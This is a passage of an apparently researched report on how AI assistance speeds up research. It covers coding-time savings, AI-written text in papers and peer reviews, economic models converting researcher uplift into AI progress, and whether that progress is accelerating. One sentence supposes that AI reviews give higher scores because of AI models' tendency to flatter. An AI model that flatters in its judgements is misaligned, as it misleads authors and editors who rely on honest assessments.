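In one of two checks on the estimates, Anthropic varied the wording of its instructions to Claude on 1,800 conversations. The estimates remained similar, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. This shows that Claude's estimates were consistent across wordings, but they could still be wrong.

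Second, it had Claude estimate the time for 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects whose developers had recorded how long each one took. The rank correlation with the recorded times, which measures how well the estimates put tasks in order, was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. On a logarithmic scale, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.67. This test was harder than METR's because Claude saw only each task's title and description, while the model in METR's test could read what had been done. Claude overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones, and overall its estimates were more often too high than too low.

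That check covers only the time needed without AI. The time needed with AI is also uncertain, because the transcripts don't show how long people spent checking or rewriting Claude's answers after the conversation ended. Anthropic thinks its speedup estimates are probably too high for this reason.

The savings also varied by task, from about 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. Anthropic suggests the gap arises because experts can already check an image quickly, whereas Claude can read and write far faster than a person. Neither study reports separate savings for tasks such as debugging a training run or choosing an experiment, so they can't confirm the ranking of AI research tasks.

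### Who benefits

People who understand a task well are more likely to succeed with an agent, but they don't necessarily gain the most from it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript, rated the person's expertise in that task from novice to expert, and judged whether the session had succeeded. "Verified" success also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code that matched the request.

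| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

These figures compare people doing similar work of similar value in the same month. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate level, so a reasonable grasp of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit.

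People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. This may be why knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to program. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must follow and notice when it breaks one. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

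The link between expertise and success may be partly an effect of the method, because users may look more expert just because their session went well. Claude judged both from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise it looked for was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user.

In several randomised trials, less experienced developers appeared to gain more from AI, and in METR's first trial, AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well. These results can be reconciled with Anthropic's because the trials compared work with and without AI, while Anthropic observed only people who were using it. Suppose novices would succeed 5% of the time without Claude and 15% with it, and experts 25% without it and 30% with it. Claude would then triple the novices' success rate and raise the experts' by only a fifth, but experts using Claude would still succeed twice as often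 as novices using it.

"Experience" also refers to different things in different studies. The developers in METR's first trial knew what they wanted and exactly where to change the code, so they were already fast without AI. Many of the experts in Anthropic's data knew what result they wanted but might have taken much longer to produce it themselves. These experts may gain the most because they can direct the agent and recognise a wrong answer but would be slow without it. The large rise in managers' output at the company that He and colleagues studied fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

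Earlier tools, such as autocomplete and chat assistants, could supply syntax that a beginner didn't know. Agents now do most of the typing and testing, leaving people to set the goal and check the result. Beginners may do both badly, which could shift the gains towards people with more knowledge, but no trial has yet compared novices and experts with and without current agents.

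## Traces of AI assistance in research papers and peer reviews

When researchers use AI to write, it leaves traces that outsiders can measure. By September 2024, AI had substantially modified more than a fifth of the text in computer science abstracts. A year later, a detection company judged that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for a leading machine learning conference. Researchers who use AI to write also post more papers. It is much less clear that their research advances faster, because a paper can be quicker to write without containing more research.

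### How to detect AI writing

Proving that AI wrote a particular paragraph is hard, but estimating how much of a large collection it wrote is easier. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) made such an estimate for peer reviews, the reports in which other researchers assess a submitted paper. They used reviews from before ChatGPT as examples of human writing. For examples of AI writing, they had an AI model review papers under the same instructions. They then counted how often each adjective appeared in each set.

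Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 21 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in a new batch of reviews, the best guess is that AI wrote 10% of the batch, since 90% of 1 plus 10% of 21 is 3. The full method uses all non-technical adjectives at once. It finds the AI share α that makes the whole batch most probable, by maximising

Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*)]

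over all sentences *x*, where *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities of finding that sentence's adjectives in human and AI writing.

When Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, the method estimated the share of AI reviews to within 2.4 percentage points. They also tried three classifiers, which label each text separately as human or AI. The best was off by 6.2 points for the conference that supplied the training examples and by 11.2 points for other conferences.

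A simpler approach is to look for words whose use jumped. In reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), "meticulous" was about 35 times as common as before and "commendable" about 10 times. If earlier trends suggest that 10% of abstracts would contain at least one word from a list of words AI often uses, and 20% do, then AI probably helped with at least 10% of all abstracts. The true share could be higher because some AI-assisted abstracts may contain none of the listed words. Kobak and colleagues studied such words in 15 million biomedical abstracts and concluded that AI had helped write at least 13.5% of those from 2024, according to *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026).

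Estimates for a whole collection can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. If AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 reviews, a classifier that catches 80% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones would flag 800 correctly and 450 wrongly, so more than a third of the flagged reviews would be human-written. But someone who knows both rates can work out the share written by AI. Subtracting 5% from the 12.5% of reviews flagged, then dividing by 75% (80% minus 5%), gives 10%.

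This correction works only if the error rates stay the same. Researchers who read a lot of AI text may start writing "meticulous" themselves, which would make the estimates too high. Newer models may use the word less, which would make the estimates too low.

### How much of the text in papers AI writes

When Liang and other researchers applied the mixture method to 950,000 papers from 2020 to 2024, they found that AI-modified text grew fastest in computer science. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), estimates the AI-modified share in September 2024 at 22.5% for computer science abstracts and 19.6% for introductions. The share was lower in methods and experiments sections.

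A newer analysis, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), estimates that 9% of the roughly 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 contained more than 50% AI text, while 61% were mostly human-written. Several hundred appeared to be entirely AI-written. Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector used in the analysis. These figures don't imply that AI use has fallen since 2024, because a paper with an AI-written abstract and a human-written body would raise Liang's estimate for abstracts but not Pangram's 9%.

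Both estimates miss AI use that leaves no trace in the text. For example, a researcher could have an agent write all the code and run every experiment, then write up the results without AI.

### How much AI writes in peer reviews

Liang and colleagues found a clear jump in AI-modified review text at machine learning conferences after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022:

| Conference | Last reviews before ChatGPT | First reviews after ChatGPT |
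|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL (robot learning) | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP (language processing) | no data | 16.9% |

The values in the first column should be close to zero, so they give a rough idea of the method's error. Reviews for 15 *Nature* journals showed no significant rise in AI text. At the conferences, AI text was more common in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in those by reviewers who had little confidence in their own assessment.

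These percentages can include text that expresses a reviewer's own opinions. Asking ChatGPT to fix typos and grammar barely changed the estimate, but the method counted text that ChatGPT had expanded from a person's outline. A reviewer who read the paper carefully, wrote down criticisms and had AI turn them into paragraphs would therefore add to the total.

For ICLR 2026, Pangram classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. In the company's test on reviews from 2022, its detector labelled about 1 in 10,000 human reviews as heavily AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated. False alarms on purely human text therefore explain almost none of the 21%.

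But reviews from 2022 predate ChatGPT, so they can't be used to test how well the detector separates reviews that AI polished from reviews that AI wrote. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five other detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they often mistook AI-polished human reviews for AI-written ones. The share of ICLR reviews in which AI supplied the judgement could therefore be well below 21%.

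Emi argues that reviewers let AI judge papers for them, since AI-generated reviews gave higher scores. Scores averaged about 4.4 in fully AI-generated reviews and 4.1 in human ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The difference could reflect AI models' tendency to flatter, but reviewers who rely on AI may also be more lenient.

### A randomised trial of reviewing rules

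Kim and colleagues tested how rules on AI use affected reviews at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One policy banned AI, while the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work.

In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, compared with 91.5% of reviewers under the looser policy. Pangram's detector rated 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, and 37.0% under the looser policy. The share of reviews under the ban that the detector did not rate as human-written (47.8%) is higher than the share of reviewers who admitted using AI, possibly because some reviewers hid their use, rule-breakers were less likely to answer the survey, or the detector made mistakes.

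The choice of policy had almost no effect on the papers' scores or on which papers ICML accepted. Under the looser policy, reviews were about 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs, who supervise the reviewing, rated them very slightly better. Reviewers who used AI said it saved them time, but the trial did not measure how long they spent. It also did not test having AI judge the papers, which both policies prohibited.

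The evidence is mixed on whether AI reviews are better than human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they tried, but they also cite a comparison of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

### What researchers disclose

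Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that 35 of 65 top computer science conferences had rules on disclosing AI use. Statements about AI use appeared in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025. Authors most often mentioned polishing text and editing code. Researchers surveyed for the study thought it more important to disclose AI help with forming hypotheses or designing the research.

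The 64% is not a reliable measure of AI use at ICLR, because authors can use a statement to say that they used no AI, and those who did use it may not disclose it. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a study of journal papers from early 2025 in which papers with statistical signs of AI use outnumbered papers that disclosed it by about 40 to one. Other studies found that people have less trust in those who disclose AI use, which gives authors a reason not to disclose it.

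Disclosure rates are also hard to compare over time because the rules are changing. ICLR is making the section on AI use mandatory for 2027. FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it, as Jacobs, Gama and colleagues explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (2026). A rise in disclosures in 2027 could mean only that more authors have to disclose.

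### Do people who use AI write more papers?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of AI and paper output. The researchers examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review, dated from January 2018 to June 2024. They compared the word patterns in each abstract with those in human abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those abstracts.

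They treated an author as an AI adopter from the month of the first paper whose abstract looked AI-assisted. They then compared the change in each adopter's monthly output with the change among similar authors who had not adopted AI:

| Preprint site | Main fields | Rise in papers after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 52.9% |
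| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 59.8% |

The gains were largest for authors who probably don't speak English as their first language. On arXiv, output rose 43.0% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 23.7% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. We would expect this if AI mainly saved time on writing, though names are a rough guide to someone's first language.

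Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. One problem is that prolific authors have more chances to be flagged. If the detector has a 20% chance of flagging any paper, it will flag at least one paper by 89% of authors who write ten, but by only 36% of authors who write two. Comparing authors with their own past output corrects for this if they were always prolific, but not if a busy spell began around the time of adoption, which is also a problem in the repository studies. The estimated gain on arXiv is also larger than the speedup implied by the time scientists reported saving in 2026, when they had much better tools. That is another reason to suspect that the estimate is too high, or that authors were splitting their work into more papers.

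The study provides little evidence about AI researchers in particular. Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core AI fields when they measured output, because those fields were growing fast for other reasons. The data also predate coding agents and reasoning models, so they would not show any gain from faster experiments.

### Polished writing has become a poor sign of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether complex writing still indicates good research. They scored each abstract by the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal, so this result does extend to machine learning.

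AI can now produce complex prose for a weak paper as easily as for a strong one. This explains why complex prose would stop predicting higher quality, but not why it would start predicting lower quality. Perhaps authors with weaker results let AI write more of the paper.

Papers with more AI text also received lower scores at ICLR 2026, according to Emi. But some reviewers may be marking papers down for how they sound rather than for their quality. A study summarised in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* found that human reviewers gave weak papers lower scores if the papers contained detectable AI text, while strong papers were unaffected.

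### The rise in submissions

Machine learning conferences are receiving many more papers. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and those to ICLR rose from about 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027. AI tools did not cause all of this increase, because the field was already growing quickly as people and money moved into it.

Theoretical computer science is a useful comparison because it is a smaller field. Submissions to STOC, one of its leading conferences, roughly doubled for 2027. The public list contained 1,665 papers in early November 2026, while STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports "~800 submissions" for 2025 and 2026. That figure is almost certainly per year, because the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027 after rises of 50% and 66% at two similar conferences, and a 50% rise from 800 is 1,200.

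They did so despite new rules that should have discouraged submissions. STOC now limits each author to five papers, names the authors and makes every submission public. Authors must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of them explains the work. The number of submissions may fall, because STOC treats any paper without a video by November 16 as withdrawn, according to its *Author Video Instructions*.

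STOC's organisers attribute the expected surge in submissions to AI, which they say has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. If they are right, some of the increase is real progress, because a correct proof of a new result advances the field whether a person or an AI found it. The number of submissions doesn't show how many of the proofs are correct or important, and the conference won't announce which papers it has accepted until February 2027.

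In machine learning, a paper is a less direct measure of progress. Its method may not work outside its authors' own tests, and leading companies keep much of their best research private. Some of the extra papers are also very weak. An editor of the journal TMLR chose ten submissions that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to discuss the work. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about it. The editor chose papers that already looked bad, so this doesn't show how common the problem is.

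AI may also be making some papers better. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger had AI look for counterexamples to the claims in mathematics papers on arXiv. It found major errors in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026 but only 1.46% of 137 from August and September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run their drafts through AI before posting them, which may explain the drop. However, 1.46% is only two papers, and an AI check is likely to miss the same errors that an author's own AI check missed.

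Some conferences now offer such checks themselves. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues report in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (2026) that, at ICML, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said the tool's feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. Those authors spent longer on their papers because of AI and may have improved their research, but the number of papers stayed the same and the text may show no sign of AI.

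## From faster coding to faster research: what economic models imply

Most of the direct evidence concerns code, but coding is only one part of research. Economic models can convert a gain in coding into a gain in research, given assumptions about how coding, other work and computing power combine. The best-known of these models gives a researcher uplift of about 2.8x when applied to Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. AI progress would speed up by considerably less than 2.8x.

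### Amdahl's law

The most cautious calculation uses Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a share *a* of the work and AI makes it *g* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / [(1 − *a*) + *a*/*g*]

Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding and the other half reading, planning and talking to colleagues. If AI makes coding 8 times faster, the same work takes 4.5 hours, a speedup of 1.78x. If AI makes coding 100 times faster, the speedup is 1.98x. It can never reach 2x, because the other four hours remain.

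Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, so it gives old-task uplift, which is how much faster they could do the work they did before AI. That suits a fixed job, such as rerunning an experiment to someone else's specification. But it underestimates the gain for researchers who can replace other work with quickly written code. For example, they could test ten versions of an idea instead of spending an afternoon deciding which one is most promising.

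### When people change how they work

In July 2026, Kwa estimated researcher uplift at Anthropic from the eightfold rise in code merged per person. The estimate assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, roughly the median of the figures people told Kwa they found reasonable. It also assumes that AI speeds up only coding.

Kwa's simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to describe output that needs more than one input:

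value of research = code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*)

When *a* is one half, this is the square-root rule from the earlier example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests. Producing 1% more code adds about 0.5% to the value of the research, however much code there already is. The researcher still does best by spending half the day coding. Those four hours now produce 8 times as much code, other work stays the same, and the value of the day rises by a factor of √8, or 2.83x.

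Under Amdahl's law, the same researcher would produce 1.78 times as much of both kinds of work. The rest of the gain comes from doing much more of the work that has become faster to do.

Cunningham and Whitfill discuss a common shortcut in economics, Hulten's theorem, that relies on a similar assumption: when a task takes 1% less time, people do 1% more of it. The shortcut weights the logarithm of each task's speedup by the share of time the task originally took. If a task that took half the time becomes eight times faster, half the logarithm of 8 is 1.04, which again corresponds to an overall speedup of 2.83x. The assumption may be reasonable for small changes but is harder to justify for an eightfold one.

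### Complements and substitutes

Code and other work may not combine in this way. If they are strong complements, extra code is almost useless without more planning and analysis. If they are close substitutes, a researcher can make up for less planning with more code.

Kwa covers both cases with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The elasticity, *σ*, measures how strongly people switch to whatever has become cheaper. If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, the ratio of code to other work rises by about *σ*%. At *σ* = 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. For other values, if people divide their time in the best way, researcher uplift *U* is

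*U* = [*a* *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *a*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

At *σ* = 0, this is exactly Amdahl's law.

Anthropic reported how much more code people merged, not how much faster they wrote it. The growth in code, *M*, equals the coding speedup multiplied by the change in the share of time spent coding. In this model, that gives

*M* = *g*^*σ* *U*^(1 − *σ*)

With *M* at 8 and *a* at one half, the two equations determine the speedup and the uplift for any chosen *σ*:

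| Elasticity (*σ*) | Coding speedup (*g*) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes, even though the other columns vary enormously. If code and other work are complements, faster coding leads researchers to spend most of their day on other work, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all day coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the extra code. A large speedup combined with highly valuable extra code would have produced far more than an eightfold increase.

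The coding speedup alone would be much less informative. If coding is 8 times faster, the formula gives an uplift of 2.2x at *σ* = 0.5 and 4.5x at *σ* = 2. Kwa therefore recommends that companies track how much code people produce, not just how fast they produce it, if they want to estimate overall uplift.

The estimate is stable partly by luck. Kwa shows that, near *σ* = 1, *σ* has no effect on uplift when code output has grown by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If output had grown thirtyfold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5x at *σ* = 0.5 and 8.5x at *σ* = 2.

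The eightfold rise is also evidence about *σ*. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, a researcher who initially spent half the day on each could at most double the amount of code, even if coding took no time. Kwa thinks *σ* is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that people spend less than 17% of their time coding and do it more than 23 times faster than before. Anthropic could test this by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

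In GitHub data from Demirer and colleagues, a similar rise in lines of code brought only 20% more releases, which is a reason for caution. The model they fitted to autocomplete had an elasticity of 0.25. However, that model held effort at later stages fixed, whereas Kwa's model lets researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. Releases are also a poor measure of research.

### How much of the extra code counts

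Kwa's estimate depends much more on two other assumptions: how much time coding took before AI, and how much of the extra code is as useful as the old code. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives these values:

| Real increase in code | Coding took a third of the time | Half | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | 2.0x | 2.8x | 4.0x |
| 4.4x | 1.6x | 2.1x | 2.7x |
| 2.7x | 1.4x | 1.6x | 1.9x |

The 4.4x row adjusts for AI writing longer code to do the same job. Kwa compared the tasks of ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial and found that they added roughly 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4. METR's main analysis of the trial found a smaller increase of 47%, which would leave an uplift of 2.3x if coding took half the time. Both estimates are imprecise and come from much older models.

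Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the eightfold figure by much more than a factor of two. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code at Anthropic, code per person was 2.5 times its earlier level. It rose to 5.8 times that level in early 2026 and 8 times that spring. Newer models don't seem much wordier than those of late 2025, so wordiness probably explains little of the later rise. But Kwa concedes that code could become more bloated if people produce more of it than they have time to read.

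AI may also speed up writing low-stakes code more than writing high-stakes code, where mistakes do more harm. Kwa models this by assuming that if AI makes writing low-stakes code 27 times faster, it makes writing high-stakes code only 3 times faster. If low-stakes code originally took between 30% and 90% of coding time, researcher uplift is 2.3x to 2.7x. Also accounting for wordiness lowers the uplift to between 1.8x and 2.1x.

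Some of the new code is for nonessential work, or "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's examples from METR include making a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other and redoing a project's whole statistical method to check one result. The model already assumes that each additional piece of code is worth less than the last, but in practice the value may fall faster than the model assumes.

If people use their time sensibly, such code is worth at least the time they spend on it. A tool that takes one hour to build with AI and would take 25 hours by hand must therefore be worth at least 4% as much as 25 hours of ordinary coding. This minimum is very low, and it doesn't hold if people build tools for fun.

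People may well be using their time badly. Coding with agents can be enjoyable, companies may encourage it, and developers in METR's first trial kept using AI even though it slowed them down. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets faster, whereas wordiness should inflate the figures by a more constant factor.

The eightfold figure is also an average over everyone who has contributed code in the past year. If 100 engineers each write 100 lines a day and 100 occasional contributors each write 10, the average is 55. If the occasional contributors stop coding and drop out of the count, the average rises to 100 without anyone writing more. Kwa thinks a change like this is unlikely to explain much. A more serious possibility is that the gains are concentrated outside research, since Anthropic's engineers also write a lot of code for its products.

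### Rush's objection

Kwa's analysis includes a comment from Nate Rush, a lead author on METR's first trial. Rush agrees that a 2x researcher uplift is plausible, but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of what remains has very little value, then real output has risen by only about 2.5 to 2.7 times, which implies an uplift of about 1.6x. Rush is also less confident than Kwa that the definition of a contributor doesn't matter.

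Kwa discusses the same weaknesses without replying to Rush separately. Each is plausible, but Kwa thinks the uplift could be below 2x only if one or more of them were very large and AI gave little help with anything except code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. After considering the weaknesses, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5x.

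Rush's doubts seem justified. If coding took half of researchers' time, the estimate falls to 2x once half of the measured code is padding or has no value. If coding took a third of their time, the estimate is only 2x even when all of the code is useful. Neither assumption is extreme. The eightfold figure is good evidence that AI helps researchers substantially, but it can't establish that the uplift is above 2x.

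### From researchers to AI progress

Even if researchers worked twice as fast, AI would not improve twice as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests a formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed of software progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute for experiments)^0.45

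The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. If compute stays the same, a researcher uplift of 2.83x makes software progress 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Doubling the speed would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5x.

The formula covers only progress in software. Greenblatt estimates that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and a third from larger training runs, which AI assistance does not directly speed up. Overall progress would then be 1.51 times as fast. Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice makes a big difference:

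| Labour exponent | Software progress at 2.83x uplift | Overall progress at 2.83x uplift | Uplift needed to double software progress | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37x | 1.24x | 10x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.77x | 1.51x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.07x | 1.71x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

The safety threshold of doubled progress concerns overall capabilities, as Cotra explains, so 5.3x is a better comparison than the 3.5x Kwa uses for the point at which Anthropic would reach that threshold.

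Anthropic's estimate was far higher. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it said that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Its staff had reported a median uplift of 4x in a survey, which would put the requirement at about 40x. Greenblatt doubts that it would take anything like that much. The formula above gives that result only if the labour exponent is about 0.25, which is below the lowest value Greenblatt considers plausible. Anthropic may instead have meant that the survey's 4x was not a real fourfold uplift, but it has not published its method.

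In practice, compute is growing too. Kwa points out that tripling compute in a year makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast, even without help from AI. If compute grew eightfold over two years and researcher uplift reached 3.5x, software progress would be about 5 times as fast, but AI assistance would account for only a doubling.

AI's effect is harder to separate from that of added compute if companies buy more chips because AI has made their researchers more productive. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses Greenblatt's formula to argue that AI explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration once such purchases are counted. METR had put AI's share at about 80%.

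### Evidence on the exponents

Greenblatt's exponents are a judgement, not a statistical estimate. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland give one argument for a large exponent on labour. They ask readers to imagine a laboratory with the usual amount of compute but fewer researchers and much less time. If it would make much less progress than a real laboratory, a laboratory with many more and much faster researchers should make much more.

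The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that the gain from faster researchers would be as large as the loss from slower ones. Suppose labour starts with a weight of 0.55 and has an elasticity of substitution with compute of 0.7. Researchers working at a tenth of their normal speed would cut progress to about a fifth of its normal rate, while researchers working ten times as fast would raise it only 2.7 times.

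Companies' spending suggests a lower exponent. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain that if a company divides its spending in the best way, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. If an extra dollar spent on researchers brought more progress than a dollar spent on chips, the company would hire more researchers until that was no longer true. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would imply an exponent of about one-third. With that exponent, an uplift of 2.83x would make software progress only 1.41 times as fast.

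However, salaries show what companies will pay for more researchers, while researcher uplift measures how much faster the existing ones work. Greenblatt argues that making researchers faster is worth much more than adding researchers. Two people can't always divide a project in half, and newcomers have to learn what the others are doing. The right exponent for speed could therefore be well above a third. The cost estimate also dates from 2024, and companies may not have been able to hire or buy as much as they wanted.

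Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used far more compute per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute close substitutes.

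But researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and those experiments have become more expensive as the models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that faster researchers achieve nothing extra without more experiments. They do not know which version is right, and their data are rough. For example, they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training.

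At present levels of uplift, the elasticity matters less than these results suggest, unless it is close to zero. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an argument from Epoch AI that takes as a rough guide an estimate of 0.7, the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing. With that value and the same starting weights, an uplift of 2.83x makes software progress 1.67 times as fast instead of 1.77. The difference would be much larger if AI took over most research, because at 0.7 even unlimited labour could make progress only about 6.4 times as fast.

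Some models leave out labour. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that how fast a company's algorithms improve depends only on how much compute it uses for experiments and how good its algorithms already are. If so, making researchers faster would not speed up progress unless it also brought in more compute. This assumption is hard to test with historical data, because staff and compute at the leading companies have both been growing by a factor of about two to three a year.

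Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies experiment by randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the exponent on labour is 0.55, doubling labour alone should increase progress by about 46%.

### Whether the speedup feeds itself

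If better AI speeds up research, and research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating even without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this loop would have to be. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, and multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research.** Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
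- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to the ECI.
- **The effect of capability on research effort.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and there is almost no direct evidence on it.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1, which requires each extra ECI point to raise research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

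They then compare this with what Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. If uplift rose from 1x to 4x over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, which is below the threshold. They think 4x is very likely an overestimate, and Greenblatt's formula would reduce it to a 2.1x gain in research, or about 5% per point.

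An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, each of those points would have added 19%, or about 10% after applying Greenblatt's formula. The calculation also combines staff estimates for Claude Mythos Preview with the score of a different model. In a note on the work, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose". Two of the paper's authors write in the same note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

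## Whether public trends show AI progress accelerating

Public tests show that AI began improving faster in about 2024, before AI tools could have helped researchers much. It is less clear that progress has sped up again since capable agents arrived. Test scores alone don't show why the models improved.

### How a time horizon is computed

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

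probability of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model should succeed on 50% of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. An agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. METR times people who are new to each task, so a "two-hour" task is one that takes a new hire two hours, not someone who knows the project.

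In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that time horizons are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight.

### From seven months to four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also noted a possible acceleration from 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks and re-estimated the trend:

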